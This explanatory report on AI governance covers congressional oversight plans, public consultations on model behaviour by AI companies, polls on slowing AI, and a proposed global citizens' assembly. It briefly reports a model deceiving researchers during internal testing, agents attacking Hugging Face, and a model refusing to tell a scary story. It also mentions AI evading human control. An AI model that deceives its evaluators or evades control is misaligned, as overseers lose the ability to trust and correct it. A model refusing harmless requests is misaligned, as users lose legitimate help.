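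Van Hollen answered with a plan that would require independent evaluation of the leading AI companies, make them liable for the harm their products do, and prohibit self-improvement that could let AI agents evade human control (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). He also wants a joint congressional committee and a new version of the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. A spokesperson for Schumer replied that the senator had been working for months on an AI agenda for January. In late November, 16 senators publicly supported Schumer and 6 supported Van Hollen.

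The Senate can create a select committee alone, whereas a joint committee needs the agreement of both houses. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, favours a joint committee as a response to automated AI research. Either kind could build expertise and question executives for years. But many such committees can only investigate, while other committees write the bills. A joint committee would do little to speed up legislation unless Congress let it send bills directly to both houses.

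From 1946 to 1977, Congress had a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that wrote nuclear legislation for both houses. The committee developed expertise, but critics came to see it as a promoter of the industry it oversaw, and Congress abolished it. A similar committee for AI would face the same danger of regulatory capture, so its members should probably rotate and hear from witnesses outside the industry.

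Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, instead proposes a bipartisan commission of public and private members, modeled on the one that investigated the September 11, 2001, attacks. That commission took about 20 months to report, and AI companies could release several generations of models in that time. But Baird also wants Congress to take some steps immediately, such as requiring embedded reviewers.

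Winning the elections doesn't give Democrats enough votes to pass most bills alone. Hickenlooper expected them to hold at most 56 of the Senate's 100 seats, and ending debate usually takes 60 votes, so they would need at least four Republicans. Trump could then veto the bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. Some Republicans are willing to help. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in September Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their AI bill. A law on testing and reporting therefore looks possible in 2027. A power to halt training will be harder to pass, because Trump has ruled out "putting on brakes".

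Hickok and Rotenberg care more about how Congress does the work than about which committee does it. They objected when Schumer held much of the Senate's 2023 discussion of AI in private meetings, and they want the next leader to hold public hearings. When senators discuss what limits to put on AI companies, voters need to hear who asked for which clause. Californians could not fully do so while lobbyists were weakening SB 53. Some evidence, such as the details of a cyberattack, still belongs in a closed session.

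## Public input into how a model behaves

Voters influence AI laws only through the politicians they elect. Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have also asked members of the public directly how their AI models should behave. These are consultations, so the companies can ignore the answers.

### A constitution from 1,000 Americans

Anthropic trains Claude partly with Constitutional AI, which uses the principles in Claude's constitution. Given a prompt and two answers, a grader model picks the answer that better fits one of the principles. Training then rewards Claude for giving the kind of answer the grader picks. Anthropic employees put together the constitution used in 2023, and Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledged that this gave developers an "outsized role" in choosing the model's values.

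That year Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tested what would happen if members of the public supplied the principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes the experiment in detail.

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who resembled the US population in age, gender, income and location. Its tools did not let the researchers match the sample by race. Participants had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. The researchers added this filter because people in earlier trials had submitted confused or off-topic statements. They assumed it would not bias the sample much, since 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But the filter required more than having heard of ChatGPT, so the sample probably left out many people who paid little attention to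 AI but may be just as affected by it.

Participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave on Polis, an online platform. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants could add their own after casting 30 votes. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project then cut the list to 275 by removing statements that were hateful, nonsensical or duplicates, and those that a constitution could not put into effect, such as "The AI should report illegal activity".

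### How Polis finds agreement

Polis looks for statements that people with different opinions all support. Its best-known use was in Taiwan, where citizens used it to discuss national issues such as how to regulate Uber. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain the method, which starts with a table of votes. An "agree" counts as 1, a "disagree" as −1 and a "pass" as 0. Here is an invented example with four voters:

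| Voter | Put the common good first | Put individual liberty first | Admit mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Carla | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dev | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Polis uses a statistical technique called principal component analysis to find where voters differ most. Everyone here wants the AI to admit mistakes, so only the other two statements determine where each voter falls on a line. A voter's position is their vote on the first of those two minus their vote on the second, divided by √2, which puts Ana and Ben at 1.41 and Carla and Dev at −1.41. With real data, Polis keeps the two directions along which voters differ most and draws a map instead of a line.

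Polis then sorts people into groups by assigning each person to the nearest group centre, recalculating the centres, and repeating. It tries between two and five groups and keeps the number that separates people most clearly. The groups come entirely from the votes, so Polis needs no information about anyone's age or party.

Finally, Polis estimates how likely a random member of each group is to agree with a statement, then multiplies the estimates. If *n* people in a group voted on the statement and *a* of them agreed, the estimate is (*a* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The extra 1 and 2 stop a handful of votes from producing an estimate of 0 or 100 percent.

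Suppose that 100 people vote, with 70 in Ana's group and 30 in Carla's:

| Statement | Agree in Ana's group | Agree in Carla's group | Agree overall | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the common good first | 68 of 70 | 3 of 30 | 71% | 0.12 |
| Refuse to tell offensive jokes | 69 of 70 | 15 of 30 | 84% | 0.49 |
| Ask when a question is unclear | 56 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 80% | 0.62 |
| Admit mistakes | 62 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 89% | 0.77 |

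All four statements would win a simple majority vote, including the first, which almost nobody in Carla's group supports. Polis gives that statement a very low score. More people support the rule about jokes than the rule about unclear questions, but Polis ranks it lower because half of Carla's group doesn't support it.

In the real experiment, Polis also sorted participants into two groups. Before the researchers removed invalid participants, one group had 708 people and the other had 386, so the larger group could have won every simple majority vote by itself.

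The researchers then kept the 95 highest-scoring public statements, to match the 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score among them was 0.723, roughly what a statement would get if 85 percent of each of the two groups agreed with it (0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72).

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, calls the process promising but also "a kind of rule by the majority". That is unfair as a description of the two groups, because neither could outvote the other. It better describes what happens to a minority too small to form its own group. If 5 percent of each group strongly rejected a statement that everyone else liked, the statement would still score about 0.90.

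Selecting only statements that both groups support also leaves out the hardest questions. Participants voted on one statement that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither got enough support from both groups, so the public's constitution includes neither. It does include instructions to choose the response that is "most acceptable" and the one with "the most good qualities", which hardly anyone would oppose. Huang and colleagues did not ask people how to weigh the principles against each other, and left that to the model.

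### What the public's principles changed

The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, which left 75 principles. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". By Huang and colleagues' count, roughly half of the concepts overlapped with those in Anthropic's constitution. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and its principles more often described good behaviour to aim for than bad behaviour to avoid.

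Anthropic trained one small model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the data, settings and number of training steps. Any difference between the two models should therefore come from the principles.

The models were about equally capable. On a broad test of knowledge and language, the one trained on the public's principles scored 72.3 percent and the other scored 72.4 percent. On school mathematics, they scored 85.6 and 85.2 percent, respectively. People who chatted with both found them similarly helpful and harmless.

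The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a test, including disability, though Anthropic described the overall difference as small. The test checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information to answer. The public's model also defended established facts more readily. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the landing was real, while the other model replied that it had no view. But some of the public's rules had silly effects. One favoured the "least scary" response, and the model refused to tell a scary story.

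The experiment showed that a company can train a capable model on principles from outside it. It did not measure how closely either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated whether models trained on them follow specific principles. The researchers also used the same training prompts for both models. Anthropic later said this was probably a mistake because some of the public's principles had little to do with those prompts.

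The two models were for research, but participants were told in the instructions that the rules would "directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior" and that voters would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". According to Anthropic's March 2024 model card for Claude 3, the experiment did lead to one new principle for that model, on respect for disability rights. Anthropic chose which principle to adopt, and participants had no way to insist on the others.

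### OpenAI's grants

OpenAI began with *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), which offered ten grants of $100,000 to outside teams to test democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow. Each team had to involve at least 500 participants. OpenAI suggested questions such as when an assistant should give medical advice or emotional support, and whom an image generator should draw when someone asks for "a CEO". OpenAI said from the start that the results would not be binding.

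OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that nearly 1,000 teams applied for grants, and that one of the winners produced guidelines that more than 72 percent of Democrats, Republicans and independents supported, even on vaccine information. Such agreement is encouraging but may not last, because many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from day to day. Some also found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others, which could make a company's plans look more popular than they are.

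The teams differed in how they treated people who don't share the consensus. One kept finding a small group who thought it was always wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, and majority voting overruled them. Another let people spread voting tokens across several statements to show how strongly they felt, and found that participants considered methods of this kind fairer. A third picked out a few positions that together represented the range of opinion, rather than looking for a single answer.

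OpenAI published the teams' code and set up a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models. It announced no changes to any model's rules as a result of the grants.

### The consultation on the Model Spec

The new team's work led to a consultation on the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. All participants had to be able to read English.

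Participants did not read the Model Spec. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each prompt, and explained their choices. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers by following the Model Spec. The model's rankings agreed with the participants' rankings about 80 percent of the time. Most of the disagreement was about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

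The 80 percent figure is weaker evidence of public approval than it looks. The AI model had been trained on data about human preferences before it was given the rules, so some of its agreement with participants may have come from that training. OpenAI also chose the prompts, and people might have objected to rules that none of the prompts tested.

Researchers, and separately an AI system, turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The company published the data and reported on both the adopted and rejected proposals. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the changes included new guidance on political content. But OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, so they could not check whether it had understood them. It was also less willing to change the rules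 at the top of the Model Spec's hierarchy, which override the rest, so the public had less influence over those rules.

OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in methods like this to "help keep humanity in control of how AI is used". A survey may not achieve this, because OpenAI is free to reject the results.

### Meta's forums with Stanford

Meta's forums give participants more time to think. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab runs them as deliberative polls, in which participants answer a survey, read briefing materials, discuss the topic in groups of 8 to 10, question experts, and then answer the survey again. Meta and Stanford recruit a representative sample in each country and help participants who need childcare or internet access.

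| Forum | Who took part | Main subject | Changes that Meta reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Principles for chatbots | It influenced decisions on chatbot memory, user notifications and a more neutral default for AI agents |
| October 2024 | 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | How personal and proactive AI agents should be | None listed by March 2026 |
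| November 2025 | 503 people in India and the United States | How people should use AI agents | None listed by March 2026 |

Cohere, DoorDash, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal joined Meta for the 2025 forum. Academics and nonprofits checked the briefing materials for balance, according to Stanford FSI's *People Shaping AI*. Participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but wary of letting them handle medical or financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if agents had to get approval before completing an action. Stanford announced a 2026 forum with more companies.

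Meta's clearest example of a forum affecting a product comes from 2022, when a forum on bullying in virtual worlds played what Meta calls a "direct role" in its decision to offer creators a tool that detects speech and helps with muting. The evidence on AI is harder to interpret. Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports overwhelming agreement that chatbots should use past conversations to improve people's experience, as long as users know about it, but Meta probably wanted its chatbots to remember people anyway. The evidence of public influence would be stronger if participants had rejected a feature Meta was planning and the company had dropped it.

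### What the companies did not ask

All these exercises were about how a model should behave. Companies asked about tone, values, refusals, memory and how much an agent may do on its own. They did not ask whether to train a more capable model, when to pause, or how much risk would be acceptable in a release.

Participants in Anthropic's experiment could vote for a rule that the AI "shouldn't act in a way that might threaten humanity". That rule covers how the model should behave, but not what Anthropic should do if it can't be sure the model will obey. A participant could have submitted a statement that Anthropic should stop training larger models, but the moderators would presumably have removed it as irrelevant.

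OpenAI limited its grants to behaviour because it could change a model's rules and compare the two versions. It can't test a decision to train a model that way, but people can still discuss the decision. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 forum in which the lab asked 202 Americans to deliberate on proposals from Colorado's AI law, so a forum can handle questions about regulation as well as design.

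The researchers and companies acknowledged these limits. Huang and colleagues wrote that their work did not cover governance decisions and could do harm by distracting people from them. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight", and described its grants as a complement to regulation, not a substitute.

### Why the companies kept the final say

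OpenAI gives the fullest explanation. Participants judged one conversation at a time, so they might approve of a persuasive political message without considering what would happen if someone used the model to send millions of them. They also judged erotica without having to weigh children's safety. OpenAI's reviewers had to consider whether a model could reliably work out a user's intentions and whether a rule was practical to implement. The company concluded that more consequential changes would need more deliberation and expert advice.

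Anthropic's experience supports the point about practicality. The first models it trained on the constitutions apologised for being harmful when someone typed "hey", and its researchers doubted they could have fixed such problems without help from the people who invented the training method.

These are good reasons not to turn a survey straight into rules, but weaker reasons for the company to be the only judge. OpenAI could have explained the danger of mass persuasion to the participants and asked them again, or let an independent panel decide which objections were serious enough to override the participants' views. A developer also has a commercial interest in many of these rules. A stricter rule on emotional support, for example, might make people spend less time with its chatbot.

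### Consultation without power

Critics call it "participation washing" when an organisation consults people to look inclusive but gives them little influence. OpenAI listed it as a danger in its call for grant applications. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) examines what Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted from such projects and what the projects achieved. The results are the better test, since a company can have good intentions and still ignore what people tell it.

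The criticism is partly right by that test. The companies chose the questions, and their staff decided which answers would affect a product. No company had promised to adopt a rule it disliked. Anthropic came closest to sharing power when it used a consensus score, rather than its own preferences, to select most of the content of a constitution, but that constitution was for a research model.

Still, Anthropic's experiment produced a constitution that reduced bias with almost no loss of ability, and OpenAI changed some of its rules in response to its consultation. The companies also published much of their data and reasoning, so outsiders can see where they departed from what people wanted. A consultation like this does the most harm if a company uses it to argue that the public has already had its say and that legislators need not get involved.

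A developer could share real power over a model's behaviour without handing over every decision. It could promise in advance to adopt any rule that scores above a set threshold, such as 0.8, unless the rule is illegal or an independent reviewer finds it dangerous. It could also promise to publish its reasons whenever it rejects a rule. Participants could be allowed to propose some of the questions, so they could raise the subjects of training and release.

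Even a binding vote on behaviour would not settle those decisions, because a model may not follow the rules people choose for it. In the 2025 consultation, participants strongly agreed with OpenAI's principles on honesty. A year later, GPT-6.1 Astra tried to deceive researchers during internal testing. OpenAI then had to decide whether to release the model, and it had not asked the public in any of its consultations how to make that choice.

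## Opinion polls and the proposal for a citizens' assembly

The companies' consultations did not ask people whether AI development should slow down. Pollsters repeatedly asked Americans this in the autumn of 2026, and most wanted slower development and independent checks on the companies. But polls record what people think before they have studied or discussed a question. The political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, have proposed a worldwide citizens' assembly whose members would study and discuss the question before deciding how fast AI should be developed.

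### What Americans told pollsters

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 percent of adults wanted mandatory independent safety standards for AI companies "even if it slows down AI development", while 9 percent opposed them. It also found that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

The Associated Press runs a separate poll, AP-NORC, with a research centre at the University of Chicago. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64 percent of adults held that view in late September, including 54 percent of Republicans, whose president opposes a slowdown. Austin cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57 percent favoured immediate federal regulation and 63 percent favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to allow time for safeguards.

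Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compares the wording of several polls, including these four:

| Poll | Dates in 2026 and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News and YouGov | September 16 to 18, 2,051 adults | What should US companies do about the speed of AI research and development? | Stop 12%, slow down 43%, keep the current pace 37%, speed up 7% |
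| Quinnipiac | September 24 to 27, 1,202 adults | Should companies stop or slow down developing powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster? | Stop 30%, slow down 47%, keep the current pace 14%, move faster 5% |
| AP-NORC | September 24 to 28, 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, not fast enough 8% |
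| The Economist and YouGov | October 2 to 5, 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | Too quickly 71%, about right 21%, too slowly 1% |

These results count against letting developers decide alone, since in every poll a majority wanted a slower pace than the companies had chosen. The polls give much less support to Garrison Lovely's prediction that the public would vote against building advanced AI at all. At most 30 percent wanted to stop, and only until someone could evaluate the systems' safety.

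People were less sure who should be in charge. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll that found little agreement about who should regulate AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on the subject, 21 percent the Republicans, and 39 percent neither party. The companies are not a popular alternative. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 43 percent of adults thought rules drafted by the industry were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9 percent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. In the same survey, 80 percent supported a federal power to block a risky system, a stronger power than Anthropic's draft bill or California's law would provide in most cases.

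### Wording, knowledge and cost

CBS and Quinnipiac asked similar questions about a week apart, but 55 percent of respondents in one poll and 77 percent in the other wanted to stop or slow AI development. Quinnipiac's question included a reason for stopping and a point at which development could resume, which probably made stopping sound more sensible. The two pollsters also recruit people differently, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

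Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* shows an even larger effect in its test of arguments about data centres. People who found an argument convincing outnumbered those who didn't by 44 points when it called for building more data centres while protecting consumers and the environment, but by only 4 points when it called for slowing or stopping "rampant construction", so a campaigner could honestly cite either result.

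Many people also know little about the subject. In a survey of 1,330 adults in early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) found that 22 percent had heard little or nothing about AI. People often answer pollsters anyway. In the late 1970s, researchers asked residents of Cincinnati about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion on it.

Guesswork can't explain the 86 percent support for the safety standards, however. If people without a real view had picked a side at random, about as many of them would have opposed the standards as supported them. Only 9 percent of the sample opposed the standards, so at most about 18 percent were guessing, which leaves at least 77 percent who really supported them. Unsure people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer proposes, so real support could be lower, but it is hard to see how it could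 be less than a majority.

A bigger problem is that the questions don't specify what people would have to give up. "Even if it slows down AI development" doesn't describe a drawback for the 64 percent who already think AI is developing too fast. Naming a specific drawback can produce a very different answer. According to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, a Politico poll found that 37 percent of people would support a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23 percent if it added $5 a month to their energy bills, and to 12 percent if it added $50. Nobody has published similar results for a slowdown, such as how many people would still want one if it delayed a cancer drug by two years.

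Pollsters have tested the most common argument against a slowdown, that China would overtake the United States. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even when the question mentioned that risk. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a similar result from the AP-NORC poll, in which about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half thought so about competing with China. The China argument therefore seems to persuade officials more than it persuades voters.

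A legislator could reasonably conclude from these polls that the public wants someone outside the companies to check them. The polls don't settle how much slower AI should develop, or what people would give up to slow it down. In *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, an interview with Tang, Frazier (2026) similarly considers polls only "broad indicators" of how the public might judge a particular proposal.

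### A worldwide assembly on the pace of AI

*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) recommended governing AI with the help of citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lottery. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) focuses on a more specific decision, how fast frontier AI should be developed. It calls for an assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both the frontier labs and national governments.

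The organisers of a 2021 assembly on climate change used two lotteries to choose members from around the world, because no list of the world's residents exists to draw names from. In the first, a computer picked 100 places, with densely populated places more likely to be chosen. Local groups then recruited several people near each place, and the second lottery filled 100 seats so that the members matched the world's population on characteristics such as age and gender. The members met online for 68 hours over about 11 weeks.

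If seats in an AI assembly were allocated by population, about 17 of every 100 members would come from China and about 4 from the United States, where most of the leading developers are. This allocation is fair if everyone's life counts equally, but an American president would probably attack it.

Landemore and Tang argue that labs and governments will slow down only if they can trust each other to do the same. That trust requires verification and a witness whom all sides find credible. Embedded evaluators could verify from inside whether a lab was keeping to its pace. But the labs invite these evaluators and write the risk thresholds they apply, so rival labs have little reason to trust their reports, and rival governments have even less.

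The assembly would provide the credible account of AI development. It would be natural for evaluators to report what a lab has built and how fast it is moving, and for the assembly's members to judge whether that pace is acceptable.

The assembly's verdict would depend on persuasion, since Landemore and Tang want assurance rather than coercion. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published a month earlier, compares the force of a global constitution for AI with that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court can enforce the declaration, but governments and campaigners cite it, and a country that violates it may damage its own reputation. Landemore also mentions tougher penalties for those who refuse to take part, including exclusion from joint safety research and from favourable deals on chips and computing power.

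A full assembly might arrive too late, so Landemore's August plan has a faster start:

- Within months, the companies' chatbots would ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do. AI models would turn the answers into a draft.
- People would then deliberate with each other online, with AI systems as facilitators, and could replace parts of the draft.
- Over several years, countries would hold their own assemblies and, where possible, referendums. A final global assembly, which the United Nations would convene, could ratify or change the result.

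Landemore admits that the chatbots could distort what people tell them. She cites an investigation by The Economist, which compared 25 AI models with survey answers from 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average person's. Another problem is that the companies would run the opening stage on their own systems, which is hard to reconcile with September's demand for independence from the labs. An outside body could reduce this conflict by writing the questions and publishing the raw answers so that others could check the summary.

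### The stag hunt behind the proposal

Landemore and Tang see two linked races, one between companies and another between the United States and China. American companies and officials use the international race as their main argument against binding rules at home. Landemore and Tang think both races resemble a stag hunt, a game named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and then the stag escapes.

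Here is an example with invented payoffs to one lab:

| | The rival paces | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The lab paces** | 4 | 0 |
| **The lab races** | 3 | 3 |

If the chance that the rival will pace is *p*, pacing yields 4*p* on average and racing yields 3, so pacing is better only if *p* exceeds 75 percent. A lab that puts the chance at 60 percent expects 2.4 from pacing, so it races, even though it would prefer that both labs paced. This may be why the race has continued even though several chief executives agreed in September that AI should develop more slowly.

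Verification could raise the lab's confidence that its rival is pacing. Suppose the lab starts out 60 percent confident, and an inspector then reports that the rival is pacing. Inspectors clear 95 percent of rivals that are pacing and wrongly clear 10 percent of those that are secretly racing. Out of 100 such rivals, they would clear 57 that are pacing (95 percent of 60) and 4 that are racing (10 percent of 40). The chance that a cleared rival is pacing is 57 out of 61, or about 93 percent, so the lab should pace.

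But if the lab suspects that the rival's inspectors are too friendly and would clear half of the cheats, it would expect them to clear 57 honest rivals and 20 cheats. The lab's confidence would then rise only to 74 percent, just short of what it needs, so it would keep racing. This is the strongest reason to want a witness that everyone trusts.

A citizens' assembly would help mainly by making inspectors more independent, for example by appointing them and questioning them in public. It can't make them better at finding a hidden training run.

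Inspectors could also limit the damage from misplaced trust. If they caught a racing rival early enough for the other lab to get 2 instead of 0, the expected value of pacing would be 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), and the break-even point would fall from 75 to 50 percent.

All of this depends on how much a lab gains by cheating. Suppose the payoff for racing against a rival that paces is 5 instead of 3, because the winner gets a decisive lead. Racing then beats pacing by 5 to 4 if the rival paces, and by 3 to 0 if the rival races. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma: the lab should race whatever it believes about its rival, and even a perfect inspection report would no longer be enough to change that.

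Penalties could solve this. If racing carried a 2-point penalty, a lab that raced would score 3 if its rival paced and 1 if its rival also raced. Pacing would then be better whenever *p* exceeded 50 percent. So Landemore's suggestion of cutting off favourable access to chips may matter more to the plan than the comparison with the Universal Declaration.

Landemore and Tang think the stag hunt is the right model because a temporary lead "might ruin everyone, the leader included". President Trump seems to expect a larger reward from winning, and told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", as Hendrix notes. Leaders act on the payoffs they expect, so an assembly would first have to convince them that winning is dangerous. Hard evidence from evaluators would probably persuade them more than a vote by citizens they don't know.

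### Assemblies that have already met on AI

In early 2024, while Belgium held the rotating presidency of the EU's Council, its foreign ministry invited 60 randomly selected people to discuss AI over three weekends. They wrote nine key messages about how the EU should handle the technology. The panel finished in April, after the European Parliament had approved the AI Act in March, so it had little chance to influence Europe's most important AI law.

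In a more recent example, officials in Snohomish County, Washington State, wanted advice on how the local government should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes how 40 residents, also picked by lot, met over three weekends and worked more than 1,000 hours in total. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations with strong consensus.

Both groups learned enough about AI to agree on detailed advice, which is encouraging. But neither had to decide how fast companies should develop AI or win the trust of rival governments. A county can follow its residents' advice about its own software without anyone else's cooperation.

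The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to be a central part of the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, for which it published recommendations in July 2026. Patel and Wilson (2025) report in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that a permanent global assembly was already being set up in 2025, with climate change as its first subject.

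### Do people change their minds, and do governments listen?

In 2019, researchers brought more than 500 American voters to Texas for a long weekend to discuss subjects such as immigration and health care. A control group stayed at home and answered the same survey. Republicans and Democrats who attended moved closer together on many of the questions that had divided them most, while the control group changed much less. This suggests that deliberation can change opinions and that the passage of time alone doesn't explain the changes.

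People can change their opinions without improving them, since they might just absorb the slant of their briefing materials. Nobody knows which way opinions on AI would move. Members might become more cautious after hearing from OpenAI's investigators, or less cautious after hearing from patients waiting for new drugs. Either result would be more informative than another poll, because members would have heard the other side.

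Governments have a mixed record of acting on assemblies' recommendations. Ireland has the best-known success. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion, and in a referendum the next year 66 percent of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. But in 2024 Irish voters rejected two amendments on family and care based on a later assembly's recommendations, after the government had changed some of the wording.

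France's climate assembly shows the risk that a government will break its promises to a citizens' assembly. In 2019 President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of its 150 members "without filter", but then rejected some and weakened others. At their last meeting, the members rated the government's use of their work at an average of 3.3 out of 10.

In 2020 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, reviewed nearly 300 deliberative processes. It had data on what happened to the recommendations in only 55 of them. Authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations in about three-quarters of those 55 cases, but an authority that ignored its assembly is less likely to have kept track. A study of local participation in Spain found that officials were less likely to adopt proposals that cost a lot or challenged existing policy, and a recommendation to slow down frontier AI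 would do both.

Some of these problems have institutional solutions. In *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, an essay series from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam warn that online participation can attract many people without giving them real influence unless an institution commits to the process. Members of Paris's permanent citizens' assembly draft proposals with city officials, so that the council receives them in a form it can adopt. The parliament of Belgium's German-speaking region must respond to its citizens' recommendations and give reasons for any it rejects.

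### What ordinary members could judge

Most members of a global assembly would not understand how reinforcement learning works, and 68 hours of meetings would not make them experts. Their lack of expertise is a better reason to give them expert help than to leave them out, as it is for the public in general.

Citizens' assemblies would be badly suited to emergencies. No assembly could have worked out in two days which agents were attacking Hugging Face. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends that an assembly set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency. Afterwards, an assembly could review whether officials had acted legitimately. Such a review could have been useful in June 2026, when Lutnick ordered restrictions on Fable without publishing a reason.

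For example, members might decide that a lab must stop training if evaluators put the chance of losing control of the model above 1 in 1,000. The evaluators could then apply this rule within days. But two competent evaluators might estimate the chance at 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000. The members would also have to decide what happens when experts disagree that much, and that decision may matter more than the threshold they pick.

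### Who writes the question?

Organisers can influence an assembly before it meets by how they frame its task. The French climate assembly had to find fair ways to cut emissions by at least 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2030, so its members were not asked whether to cut them. An AI assembly asked how fast to develop superintelligence would likewise start by assuming that someone should develop it, an assumption Lovely objects to. Navigator's results on data centres also show how much a slanted description can matter.

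The members might have some protection if they could rewrite the question, call their own witnesses and see briefings from people who disagree with each other. An assembly that relied on AI companies for its budget would lose the independence that Landemore and Tang consider essential.

Random selection doesn't remove every bias either. Usually only a small share of the people invited accept, and they tend to be more interested in politics than everyone else. Organisers can correct for age or education, but correcting for interest in politics is much harder. Brennan and Freiman, in *Demographic Tokenism in Lottocracy*, also question a common argument for choosing rulers by lot, that they would mirror the population. In a global assembly with only 100 seats, most countries would have no members.

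Another difficulty is that most people would not take part in the assembly. If 100 members changed their minds after weeks of discussion, billions of others would not have followed the reasoning and might reject the verdict. Broadcasting the sessions would help, and a referendum would help more, but both would take time. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on random selection and deliberation, and should pay more attention to lasting publics and how they shape what people do together.

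### Authority and China's consent

Landemore and Tang's assembly would have no power to stop a training run. Giving it that power would create a new group of decision-makers whom voters couldn't remove. A legislature could avoid both problems by promising to vote on the assembly's recommendations within a fixed time and to publish its reasons if it rejected them.

China's absence would be harder to deal with. For China to take part, its government would have to let organisers recruit members freely, protect members who disagreed with it, and admit inspectors to Chinese data centres. It also has its own plans for global AI governance. In July 2026, Xi Jinping opened a conference in Shanghai that included a meeting on the subject with representatives from dozens of countries. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* warns that institutions founded only in Washington and allied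 forums would leave everyone else to manage the consequences.

The Chinese government might prefer an assembly under the United Nations to one that American companies paid for, and China would have more seats than any other country except perhaps India. But the government would not control a fairly chosen group, and that might matter more to it than the number of seats.

Without China's participation, the assembly could still increase trust between American labs, but their main excuse for racing would remain. A national assembly that advised Congress is a more realistic place to start. It would not need any foreign government's permission, and its members could consider the downsides of slowing down, which the 2026 polls mostly left out.
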